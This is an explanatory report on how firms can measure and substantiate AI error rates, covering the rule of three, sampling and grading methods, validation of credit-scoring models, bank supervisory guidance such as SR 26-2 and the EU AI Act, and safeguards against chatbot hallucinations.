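The approximation, which doctors call the rule of three, works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some surgeons were reporting zero deaths from keyhole operations. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials.

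To support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 100,000, $3/n$ must be no more than 1/100,000, so reviewers have to check about 300,000 outputs without finding an error. If they find one error, the requirement rises to about 474,000 outputs, and if they find two, to about 630,000. The firm should choose how many outputs to check before it starts, because the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds if it keeps reviewing until the result looks good enough.

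This assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share $s$ of them, the rate of visible errors is $sp$, and the requirement becomes

$$n \approx \frac{3}{s\,p}$$

Reviewers who miss a fifth of errors have $s = 0.8$, so they would need 375,000 checks with no errors found. For this reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero harms to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harms, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

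| Outputs checked, no errors found | Upper bound on error rate | If reviewers miss a fifth of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 27 |
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 1 in 133 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 800 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 |

If a firm checks 500 outputs and finds no errors, it can claim only that the model's error rate is below 0.6 percent. A model that makes one error in 500 outputs would still get through 500 checks without an error 37 percent of the time. Across 5.4 million summaries, an error rate of 0.6 percent would mean 32,400 summaries with errors, while a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 54.

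Tests of about this size are common. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports a trial in which physicians gave detailed safety feedback on 100 AI-drafted hospital summaries. They judged one likely to cause moderate harm and none likely to cause severe harm, but the rate of severe harm could still be as high as 3 percent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests of whether models produce harmful content. On 520 prompts, a model that responds harmfully once in 1,000 times would get a perfect score 59 percent of the time.

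The rule of three gives an upper bound, not a best guess, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes it as pessimistic. A company that finds no errors in 500 checks may have a true error rate far below the 0.6 percent bound, but it needs evidence for any lower rate it advertises.

Measuring an error rate takes more data than showing that it is below some limit. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), a guide to evaluating speaker recognition, cites a rule that an estimate needs at least 30 observed errors. If a model makes 1 error in 100,000 outputs, finding 30 would take about 3 million outputs. The lender from the earlier sections just meets this rule, since its staff found 30 wrong answers among 1,000 about fees. The 95 percent interval for that error rate runs from about 2 to 4 percent.

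### Fewer reviews for the same claim

Reviewing 300,000 outputs by hand is rarely practical. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* reports a study in which a well-trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. At that pace, labeling 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 people working full time for a year. So it made sense for Pieces to have an AI screen summaries first.

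A firm that does this must find out how many errors the screening misses. It could plant 200 severe errors in otherwise correct summaries. If the AI catches 180 of them, $s$ is about 0.9, and the firm needs to screen some 333,000 summaries instead of 300,000. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, in which case the true $s$ is lower. Having doctors check 500 of the summaries that the AI cleared would not be enough, because even if they found no errors, the error rate among cleared summaries could still be as high as 0.6 percent.

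Another way to save work is to test more where the model fails more. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small language models school math problems, varying the names and numbers. Failures clustered on a few inputs. In a problem about juggling, 82 percent of one OpenAI model's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A test that left out 2/7 would have missed most of these failures, however many questions it contained.

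Their method first learns which inputs tend to cause failures, then tests those inputs more often and corrects for having done so:

$$\text{estimated error rate} = \frac{w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + \dots + w_m e_m}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of test questions, and $e_i$ is 1 if the model fails on question $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_i$ is how often such a question comes up in real use, divided by how often it comes up in the test. Suppose questions about refinanced loans make up 1 percent of the lender's chatbot traffic but half of its 1,000-question test. If the model gets 50 of those 500 questions wrong, each counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, of an error, and together they add 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate.

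In the best case, this gave equally precise estimates with 156 times fewer runs. It also separated models that would have looked equally good on ordinary tests. On one problem, two models with over 99.9 percent accuracy failed at rates of 0.025 and 0.061 percent. But Kim and colleagues used problems with known answers, so software could mark the models' responses.

### What the error rate leaves out

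An error rate depends on what counts as one error, even when it comes from 300,000 careful checks. If one sentence in 1,000 is false and each summary has 40 sentences, about 4 percent of summaries contain a false sentence. A vendor could truthfully advertise either 0.1 percent or 4 percent. A summary that omits a patient's allergy may contain no false statement, so a hallucination rate would not count it, yet missing details were the main remaining concern in the trial that epocrates reports.

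Severity is harder to define, and Pieces says the industry has no standard for it. The lender might decide that quoting a late fee of 34 dollars instead of 35 is minor and that telling a customer she owes nothing is severe. It should write these definitions down before the review and have two people grade some of the same answers separately. If they often disagree about what is severe, the severe error rate depends mostly on who did the grading.

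A test also has to resemble the way the model will be used. Workado's detector is the plainest example of a mismatch, but even careful studies only support claims about conditions like those they tested. Stanford University (2026) describes a ten-week pilot of AI discharge summaries with 11 physicians on one 24-bed unit. The results are good evidence about that unit but weaker evidence about a children's hospital. A February 2026 NIST report separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, common evaluations conflate different measures of performance and often don't quantify uncertainty adequately.

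Questions from public benchmarks also leak into training data, so a model can score well because it has seen the answers. In July 2026, NIST started a program that tests models on datasets their developers can't access, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. The lender can protect itself similarly by writing its own test from customers' questions, keeping it private, and making sure the provider doesn't train on what the lender sends.

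Firms often have a second AI do the grading. Suppose that the grader catches 80 percent of wrong answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of correct ones. If the chatbot is wrong once in 1,000 answers, the grader will flag nearly 11 in 1,000, and more than nine-tenths of those will be false alarms. People can weed out false alarms by checking the flagged answers, but they won't see the errors that the grader missed. A grader built on the same model as the chatbot may share its mistaken beliefs and miss exactly those errors. (A later section covers the error rates of particular detection tools.)

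An average error rate can also hide a group of users whom the model serves badly. If 90 percent of customers write in English and get 1 percent wrong answers, and the other 10 percent write in Spanish and get 11 percent wrong, the overall error rate is only 2 percent. The rule of three applies to each group separately. If a test of 500 answers, 50 of them in Spanish, finds no errors, the error rate for Spanish speakers could still be as high as 6 percent.

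Finally, a test result applies only to the version that the firm tested. A provider may replace the model, and the lender may change the chatbot's instructions, its search tool or the fee schedule, any of which can alter the answers. That is why it makes sense for the FTC to require Workado to have sufficient evidence each time it repeats a claim. After every change, the lender can rerun the same 1,000 questions and look at the answers that went from right to wrong. It should also replace some questions regularly so that staff don't tune the chatbot to the test.

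### Models that predict something checkable

The lender's credit-scoring model is easier to test than its chatbot, because the lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid. It can use out-of-time testing, training the model on loans from 2021 through 2023 and testing it on loans from 2024. If it instead set aside a random tenth of the 2021–2023 loans for testing, those loans would come from the same economy as the training loans, and the test would probably overstate the model's accuracy.

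Calibration compares the predicted risks with what happened. Suppose the lender sorts 10,000 borrowers from 2024 into three groups by predicted risk:

| Average predicted risk | Borrowers | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 100 | 110 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 150 | 165 |
| 15% | 2,000 | 300 | 380 |

If defaults were independent, the actual number in a group would typically differ from the expected number by about $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, which is 10 in the first group, 12 in the second and 16 in the third. The first two differences could easily be due to chance. The third is five times the typical size, so the model underestimates the risk of its riskiest borrowers, unless something like a factory closure caused many of them to default together.

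Good calibration isn't enough, because a model that gave every borrower the average risk would be perfectly calibrated overall but useless for choosing among them. The lender also has to check how well the scores separate people who default from people who don't. Neither test covers applicants the lender refused, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

Back-testing compares the forecasts the model made, or would have made, at past dates with what followed. The lender has to use only data that was available on each date. A forecast for March must not use a missed payment that the credit bureau recorded in May, but staff can easily include it by mistake when they rebuild old records from today's database.

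These tests are slow, because it may take a year or more to learn whether a new borrower will default. Meanwhile, the lender can monitor drift, meaning changes in the applicants or in how their data relate to default. A common measure is the population stability index:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the share of applicants in score band $i$ when the lender built the model, and $a_i$ is the share now. If the shares in three bands were 50, 30 and 20 percent and are now 35, 30 and 35, the index is about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.1 deserves a look and anything above 0.25 calls for action. The index shows that the applicants have changed, but not that the forecasts have become worse. It can also stay at zero while, for example, a rise in interest rates makes the same applicants riskier. The lender should therefore track early signs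 such as first missed payments too. The next section covers what bank supervisors expect of this kind of validation.

### Free text has no outcome to wait for

Pieces' products include both kinds of output. Its software writes summaries and also predicts when patients will leave the hospital. In a case study, Pieces Technologies (2024) reports 70,388 discharge predictions and a 73.7 percent "adjusted success rate" for predictions that a patient would leave today or tomorrow. Readers need to know what "adjusted" means to interpret that rate, but the hospital can see within two days whether each of these predictions was right.

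Many differently worded summaries of the same patient record would be acceptable, so software can't check a summary simply by comparing it with a correct answer. Someone has to check each statement against the record, which may itself be wrong. Pieces' 2023 press release cites studies that found serious factual errors in as many as 10 percent of patient records. Mistakes in a summary may also go unreported, because doctors may miss them or fix them without telling anyone.

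Questions about fees fall between these cases. The fee schedule lists the late fee, and software can extract the amount from the chatbot's answer and compare the two. If each test cost one cent, the lender could support even a claim of 1 error in 100,000 with 300,000 tests for 3,000 dollars, provided that the questions were as varied as those of real customers. But if a customer asks whether she should pay off her loan early, a person has to judge the answer. The lender can therefore support much stronger claims about the chatbot's answers on amounts and dates than about its advice.

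### A claim the lender could defend

Suppose the lender wants to advertise the chatbot's accuracy. Its test record should state at least the following:

| Element | What the lender records |
|---|---|
| Task | Stating the amounts and due dates of car-loan fees |
| Population | Questions that customers asked in English on the website in October 2026 |
| Error | A wrong amount or date, or a false statement that no fee applies; "I don't know" counted separately |
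| Sample | 3,000 answers picked at random; two reviewers checked each against the schedule then in force |
| Interval | 24 errors, or 0.8 percent; 95 percent interval from 0.5 to 1.2 percent |
| Date | Review finished on November 14, 2026 |
| Version | The identifiers of the model, instructions, search settings and fee schedule |

With this record, the lender could say that the chatbot gave correct amounts and dates in more than 98 percent of its answers about car-loan fees in October, and show the details to anyone who asked. The claim would hold even if the reviewers had missed a tenth of the errors. The lender could not yet claim "more than 99 percent", because the sample was that accurate but part of the interval falls below 99 percent. At the same error rate, it would have to check about 10,000 answers to support that claim. Testing only fee questions would not support a claim of "accurate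 answers to all your loan questions", however many answers the lender checked.

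## Must a firm understand how a model works, or is it enough to test it?

A lender that has checked its scoring model's forecasts against the outcomes of thousands of finished loans has good evidence that the model works on similar loans. Bank supervisors have traditionally also wanted an explanation of why the model should work. A lender with an opaque model may be unable to give one. Whether it should be allowed to use the model anyway depends on what an explanation would add to the tests.

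### A pattern that passes the tests

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of readable rules, one of which assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that relied on the model to send these patients home would have taken away the care that lowered their risk.

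The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. Although they could have corrected it for asthma, they feared that it had learned other such patterns that nobody could see. Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, described the decision with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). More test data from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in those records had received intensive care too.

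Something similar could happen to the lender's score. The US government paused payments on federal student loans in March 2020, and borrowers didn't have to resume paying until October 2023. A model trained on loans from 2021 through 2023 might give student debt little weight, because people who had it weren't paying it. A test on loans from 2024 would show only part of the change. Through September of that year, borrowers could miss student loan payments without damage to their credit reports, which left them more money for other debts.

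Suppose that 1,000 of the lender's next 10,000 borrowers have student loans, that the model predicts a default risk of 5 percent for everyone, and that 9 percent of the student borrowers default. The student borrowers then have 90 defaults instead of the predicted 50, a gap of nearly six times the typical chance variation. Across all 10,000 borrowers, there are 540 defaults instead of the predicted 500, which is less than twice the typical variation and might not worry anyone. The lender would find the problem if it thought to check student borrowers separately. An analyst who could see that the model gave student debt almost no weight would probably think of that check before the lender made the loans.

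The analyst also has to judge correctly which patterns are mistakes. Suppose the model rates people who never use their credit cards as slightly riskier than people who use them a little. An analyst might remove that pattern as a mistake, but it could be right, since people who don't borrow leave little recent evidence of how they repay. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a similar concern from Dutch supervisors. Banks' own models for calculating capital must give "plausible and intuitive" results, yet AI models sometimes give unintuitive estimates that turn out to be better.

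### Aspirin and lithium

The philosopher Alex John London defended the use of well-tested black boxes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies moods. London argues that when knowledge of causes is patchy, as it often is in medicine, the ability to produce and verify a result can matter more than the ability to explain it. If hospitals had to prefer explainable systems to more accurate ones, some patients would get worse care.

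Medicine also has examples of good explanations that misled doctors. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats are associated with sudden death. A randomized trial then found that patients on two of these drugs were more than twice as likely to die as patients on a placebo.

London's argument applies only partly to the lender's score. A drug trial assigns the treatment at random, whereas the lender learns about repayment only from people it approved. It could get closer to a trial by approving a random sample of the applicants its model would refuse. If it lent to 500 people with a predicted risk of 25 percent, it would learn their true default rate to within about 4 percentage points. But about 125 of them would default, and at 6,000 dollars each the lender would lose about 750,000 dollars before counting interest,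 while the borrowers who defaulted would also be worse off.

Credit markets also change faster than human bodies do. Aspirin acts on the same chemistry as it did in 1900, but one government decision can change how student debt affects a borrower's finances. The comparison with aspirin is even weaker for the rented chatbot, because its provider can change the model without telling anyone. Refused applicants are also often entitled to reasons, whereas patients have no legal right to know why a drug worked. London's argument is about reliability, so a lender that accepts it must still be able to find those reasons.

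On the narrower question of whether the scores are right, London's position is persuasive when the loan records conflict with the analysts' intuitions, and the lender should usually believe the records. In the asthma and student loan cases, however, the records are accurate but the future won't resemble them. Even a partial understanding of the model helps here, because it suggests what else to test. London himself would restrict a system to the specific tasks on which somebody has validated it, so a lender that had tested a score on personal loans would need to test it again before using it for car loans.

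### American guidance in 2011 and 2026

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on the risks of using models, which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Both versions call for understanding as well as testing, but the new one is more flexible about what counts as understanding.

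| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness: does the design make sense? | Document the theory and logic, generally supported by published research and sound industry practice | Review design, assumptions and data; interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical than theory for some models |
| Outcomes analysis: do forecasts match events? | Compare outputs with outcomes, including by back-testing | The same, in a form that suits the model and the available data |
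| Monitoring | Continuous, plus a review of each model at least once a year | Frequency depends on the model, its importance and new data |
| Effective challenge: can critics force changes? | Informed critics with the incentives, competence and influence to do so | Objective experts with the expertise, independence and standing to do so |

The 2011 approach to conceptual soundness suited scorecards, where an analyst had chosen each input and could defend the choice. Nobody chooses the thousands of interactions in a model built from 800 small trees, so the lender has no theory to document beyond the training procedure. Under SR 26-2, its validators could instead use a method such as SHAP to see which inputs drive the scores, or compare the model with another.

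Benchmarking can only partly replace theory. In 2011 the agencies treated it as part of monitoring, where it shows whether two models' outputs differ. If the lender trains a second complex model on the same loans from 2021 through 2023, both may treat student debt as harmless, and their matching results would wrongly reassure the validators. A simple additive model would be a better benchmark here. It would probably contain the same mistake, but validators could see it and check whether the complex model contains it too.

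Effective challenge depends mostly on the people doing it. A validator who understands the scoring model but reports to the head of lending, whose bonus depends on loan volume, may find it hard to delay a launch. The agencies mention such conflicts of interest, but they now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review rather than on the bank's organizational structure. A bank can use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent, as long as it watches the model's limitations more closely. For example, it could cap the size of loans the model may approve.

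### Guidance that a bank may disregard

According to SR 26-2, failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". This disclaimer is a smaller change than it appears, because the agencies had adopted rules in 2021 under which examiners don't criticize banks for departing from guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists it among the main changes from 2011.

A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. Suppose a bank uses an unvalidated score to decide $2 billion of loans and cannot tell examiners how many of them are likely to default. The examiners couldn't cite the bank for ignoring SR 26-2, but they could argue that lending this way endangers it. They would have to prove the danger, which is harder than pointing to a missing validation report. Law360's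 *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make supervisory criticism harder to issue, warning that they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks generally fall outside it unless they have many complex models or do business beyond traditional community banking. If the imaginary lender were a bank with $8 billion in assets that made most of its loans using one opaque score, it could well fall under this exception. It probably wouldn't if its loan officers decided each case by hand.

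The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the guidance to national banks, also withdrew two documents that dealt more directly with scores like the lender's: a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models and a 2021 handbook for examiners. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the handbook as an example of what supervisors should do. Under the handbook, if a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, someone had to determine whether the model was explainable enough for its particular use.

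Other laws still require some testing. Regulation B allows a lender to use age as a predictor in a credit score only if the scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The lender must validate the system by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically, but doesn't have to know why the inputs predict default. On this point, American law comes close to London's view.

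### The missing guidance on chatbots

SR 26-2 doesn't cover the lender's chatbot, because another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls through their ordinary risk management. Novelty is a weak reason for giving no guidance, since it also makes it harder for a bank to work out what to do. But detailed rules written in April 2026 might well have been out of date by the end of the year.

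The agencies said in April that they would issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They don't appear to have issued it by early December. The request would only ask for comments, so any new guidance probably won't come soon.

Regulators now ask banks about AI during routine examinations, according to a June Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). The umbrella group for state bank supervisors has since published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. However, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for less demanding oversight of small firms, as Randall (2026)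 reports in *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*.

The OCC's November framework for examiners fills part of the gap. It treats a lack of explainability as a factor that can raise the risk of a use, along with the consequences of an error and how easily the bank can reverse it. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may adapt the principles of model risk management to systems that give varying answers or that a supplier keeps updating. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. So a bank could accept that nobody understands why its chatbot misquotes a fee in 3 answers out of 50, and concentrate on keeping those answers from customers who are about to pay.

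The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American broker-dealers, named hallucinations as a risk of generative AI in its 2026 oversight report. It warned that a model might misstate a rule or get client or market data wrong, and that people might then base decisions on the error. It suggested that firms test for accuracy and reliability, log prompts and answers, track which model version they used, and have people review outputs. A firm can do all of this without seeing inside the model. FINRA's existing rules on supervision and customer communications apply whether or not a firm uses AI.

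### Why strict rules would bar complex models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues examined guidance on models from Canada, Japan, the Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States as it stood in 2025. Most of it didn't mention explainability, but much of it assumed that people could understand a model. Boards had to understand their banks' models well enough to challenge them, developers had to document the models' logic, and independent validators had to judge whether it was sound. Interpreted strictly, these requirements would rule out deep neural networks and large language models, because nobody can document how billions of parameters lead to a particular output.

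Risk ratings make this worse, because supervisors want banks to examine risky models more closely, and complexity raises a model's rating. Opaque models used for important decisions therefore attract the most demands for explanation, although they are the hardest to explain. The extra scrutiny is partly justified, since an unexplained error matters more in a mortgage decision than in an internal memo. But a bank that could never satisfy the demands would have to drop the model, even if it predicted defaults better than any alternative.

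The paper's first, modest suggestion is that developers should have to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones under a variety of conditions. Suppose the lender would approve 10,000 loans with either a readable scorecard or a complex model, and 410 borrowers would default if it used the scorecard. If the complex model reduced that to 400, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the lender should use the scorecard. If it reduced defaults to 300, the lender would have a serious argument for the complex model.

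The more far-reaching suggestion is that a supervisor could grant a waiver to a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard but performs "unambiguously and significantly" better than simpler alternatives. In return, the bank would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests (some of them by outsiders), closer human oversight and automatic circuit breakers that stop the model under extreme conditions. For instance, the lender's system could send all applications to loan officers whenever more than a tenth of a day's applicants had incomes or debts outside the range in the training data. Where errors could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly, which would probably mean keeping the old scorecard in working order.

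Critics could object that the waiver depends on proof of good performance, when the main worry about opaque models is that they will fail in cases the tests didn't sample. The safeguards only partly address this. A circuit breaker flags applicants who look unusual, but the student borrowers looked entirely normal, and only the meaning of their debt had changed. The premise that complex models perform better is also disputed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute found that complex models may not always predict more accurately than interpretable ones.

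Models that banks use to calculate their own capital requirements need firmer limits, because a bank benefits when its model underestimates risk. The paper proposes allowing complex models only for certain kinds of exposure, or putting a stricter output floor under their results. Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, already has such a floor. In simplified form, for a bank with a single portfolio,

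$$\text{RWA} = \max\big(\text{RWA}_{\text{model}},\; f \times \text{RWA}_{\text{standard}}\big)$$

where RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, the amount of lending after adjustment for risk, and $f$ is 72.5 percent once the rules are fully phased in. Suppose a bank has 100 million dollars of consumer loans. The standard method weights them at 75 percent, which gives 75 million, while the bank's model gives only 40 million. The floor is 72.5 percent of 75 million, or about 54.4 million. If the bank needs capital of 8 percent, it must therefore hold about 4.35 million dollars instead of the 3.2 million that its model implies. With a stricter floor of, say, 90 percent for opaque models, it would have to hold 5.4 million.

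The floor limits the damage an overly optimistic estimate can do, even if no one understands the model. It doesn't help an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses, so it couldn't replace explanations or validation for the lender's score. It also weakens the incentive to build a better model, since the bank gains nothing from estimates below the floor.

### Six other answers

Supervisors outside the United States range from tolerant to very strict, and some have changed their positions since the Financial Stability Institute's paper appeared in September 2025.

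In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Under these principles, a lack of explainability counts toward a model's complexity, which affects how closely the bank must examine it. The principles therefore make an opaque model more expensive to use, but they do not prohibit it.

Canada's 2023 draft of guideline E-23 went further and would have required validators to make sure that the relevant people could understand the model. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks, defines models broadly enough to include AI, and scales its expectations to each model's risk. A Canadian lender can't exclude its AI systems from the guideline as too new, as an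 American bank can under SR 26-2.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore reviewed banks' practices in 2024 and found no established methods for explaining the output of generative AI. It also noted that for some new uses, banks lack correct answers to test against. A bank that cannot explain a model may therefore be unable to rely on testing instead. In November 2025 the authority proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, including those that use generative AI and agents. Under the proposal, firms would judge the importance of each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it, and match their controls to the result.

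The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates has the strictest rule on outside suppliers. If a firm doesn't fully understand a third-party model, it must not consider the model fit for purpose. A lender can use this rule to press a vendor for the formula behind a secret credit score, since the vendor loses the sale if it refuses. If the rule also covers chatbots, no firm in the Emirates could rent a large language model, because even the providers don't fully understand them.

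Japan's supervisor takes nearly the opposite view, accepting that validation of a third-party model may have to rest on the best information available. SR 26-2 is closer to Japan's position than to the Emirates'. Under it, a bank should develop an understanding of a vendor's model, including its design and the data behind it, but the agencies recognize that the vendor may withhold code, data and methods. The bank can partly make up for this by monitoring the model's results itself. More detailed American guidance on outside suppliers may follow. Four federal agencies proposed guidance in September 2026 and extended the comment period in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

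In a July 2025 paper, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors says supervisors should require insurers to explain outcomes meaningfully, especially where they affect consumers or solvency. It suggests several ways to do this. An insurer could use only simple models, use a complex model only to challenge and refine a traditional one, or combine a complex model with tools like SHAP while recognizing the tools' limits. If none of this explains the model well enough, the insurer should consider adding guardrails and human oversight, and document them. If the model can't be trusted in unfamiliar conditions, it should fail safely or pass the case to a person. For example, an insurer could have staff handle all storm claims from a region whose storms aren't in the model's training data.

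### The AI Act: instructions, accuracy, monitoring

The EU's AI Act has binding rules on the same subject for high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm. The Act doesn't require anyone to fully understand a model's inner workings.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and the foreseeable circumstances in which the system could cause harm. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the system performs for particular groups and give information that helps deployers interpret its output. A lender that bought its score from a vendor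 could thus learn that the vendor had tested it only on people with at least two years of credit history, but the lender still might not learn the formula.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It sets no minimum figure, because what is appropriate depends on the system's purpose. The provider must declare its accuracy figures in the instructions, so the sample sizes and intervals discussed in the previous section matter. A declared accuracy of 95 percent means little if the provider tested the system on only 40 loans. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later training. Credit scoring is prone to this problem because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

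Article 26 requires the lender, as a deployer, to follow the instructions, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. A bank that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law is deemed to meet the monitoring duty.

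The imaginary lender trained its own scoring model, so in the EU it would be both provider and deployer. It couldn't blame a vendor for missing instructions, and it would have to produce the accuracy figures itself. Its fee chatbot normally wouldn't be high-risk, so these three articles wouldn't apply to it.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them, largely because the technical standards that firms need for compliance weren't ready. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Act also generally exempts systems already in use on the relevant date until their design changes significantly. If a lender introduces a credit-scoring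 system in November 2027, whether the rules apply to it may therefore depend on whether routine retraining counts as such a change. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that bank guidance is also unclear about what counts as a change to an AI model.

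## Which safeguards reduce false statements, and by how much?

About 3 in every 100 of the chatbot's answers about fees are wrong, and the lender often can't explain why. The lender can still try to prevent wrong answers, or catch them before customers read them. Any measure around a model that does either is called a truthfulness safeguard, or guardrail. Some safeguards change what the model reads before it answers, some make it decline to answer more often, and others check the finished answer.

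### Supplying the documents

Most firms start with retrieval. Software splits a firm's documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a customer asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and sends them to the model. The model can then copy from these passages, and people can check its answer against them. Engineers call this grounding the answer.

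LexisNexis and Casetext, which sell legal research tools, have advertised retrieval as a way to eliminate hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested such claims at Stanford with more than 200 legal questions. They fixed their method in advance so that they couldn't adjust it to the results, and counted a response as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions, and the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on 17 to 33 percent.

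Retrieval probably accounts for much of the difference, but the tools may also have differed from GPT-4 in other ways. Some of their errors occurred because the search returned cases with similar wording that didn't apply. Others occurred because a tool accepted a false premise in the question. When the researchers asked one tool why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, it gave reasons, although she had joined the majority.

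These rates are for the tools of early 2024, and current models would presumably do better. The lender's fee questions are also easier than the legal ones, because one schedule contains the answer. But when a customer asks whether she can skip a payment after losing her job, her question is more like the legal ones, since the answer may depend on her contract, a hardship policy and state law.

Retrieval also doesn't stop a model from guessing when the search finds nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues (2025) make this point and trace the guessing to how developers grade models.

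### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues prove that when a test gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", declining to answer is never the best strategy, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

A model can make fewer false statements by declining to answer more questions. Kalai and colleagues cite results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and declined 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined 52 percent. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many false statements.

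The proposed remedy is to announce a penalty for errors in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence that the tester wants. A model with a probability $p$ of being right can then expect

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 90 percent, for example, a wrong answer costs 9 points. The lender could set its own threshold in the same way. If it thinks that misquoting a late fee does nine times as much harm as quoting it correctly does good, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

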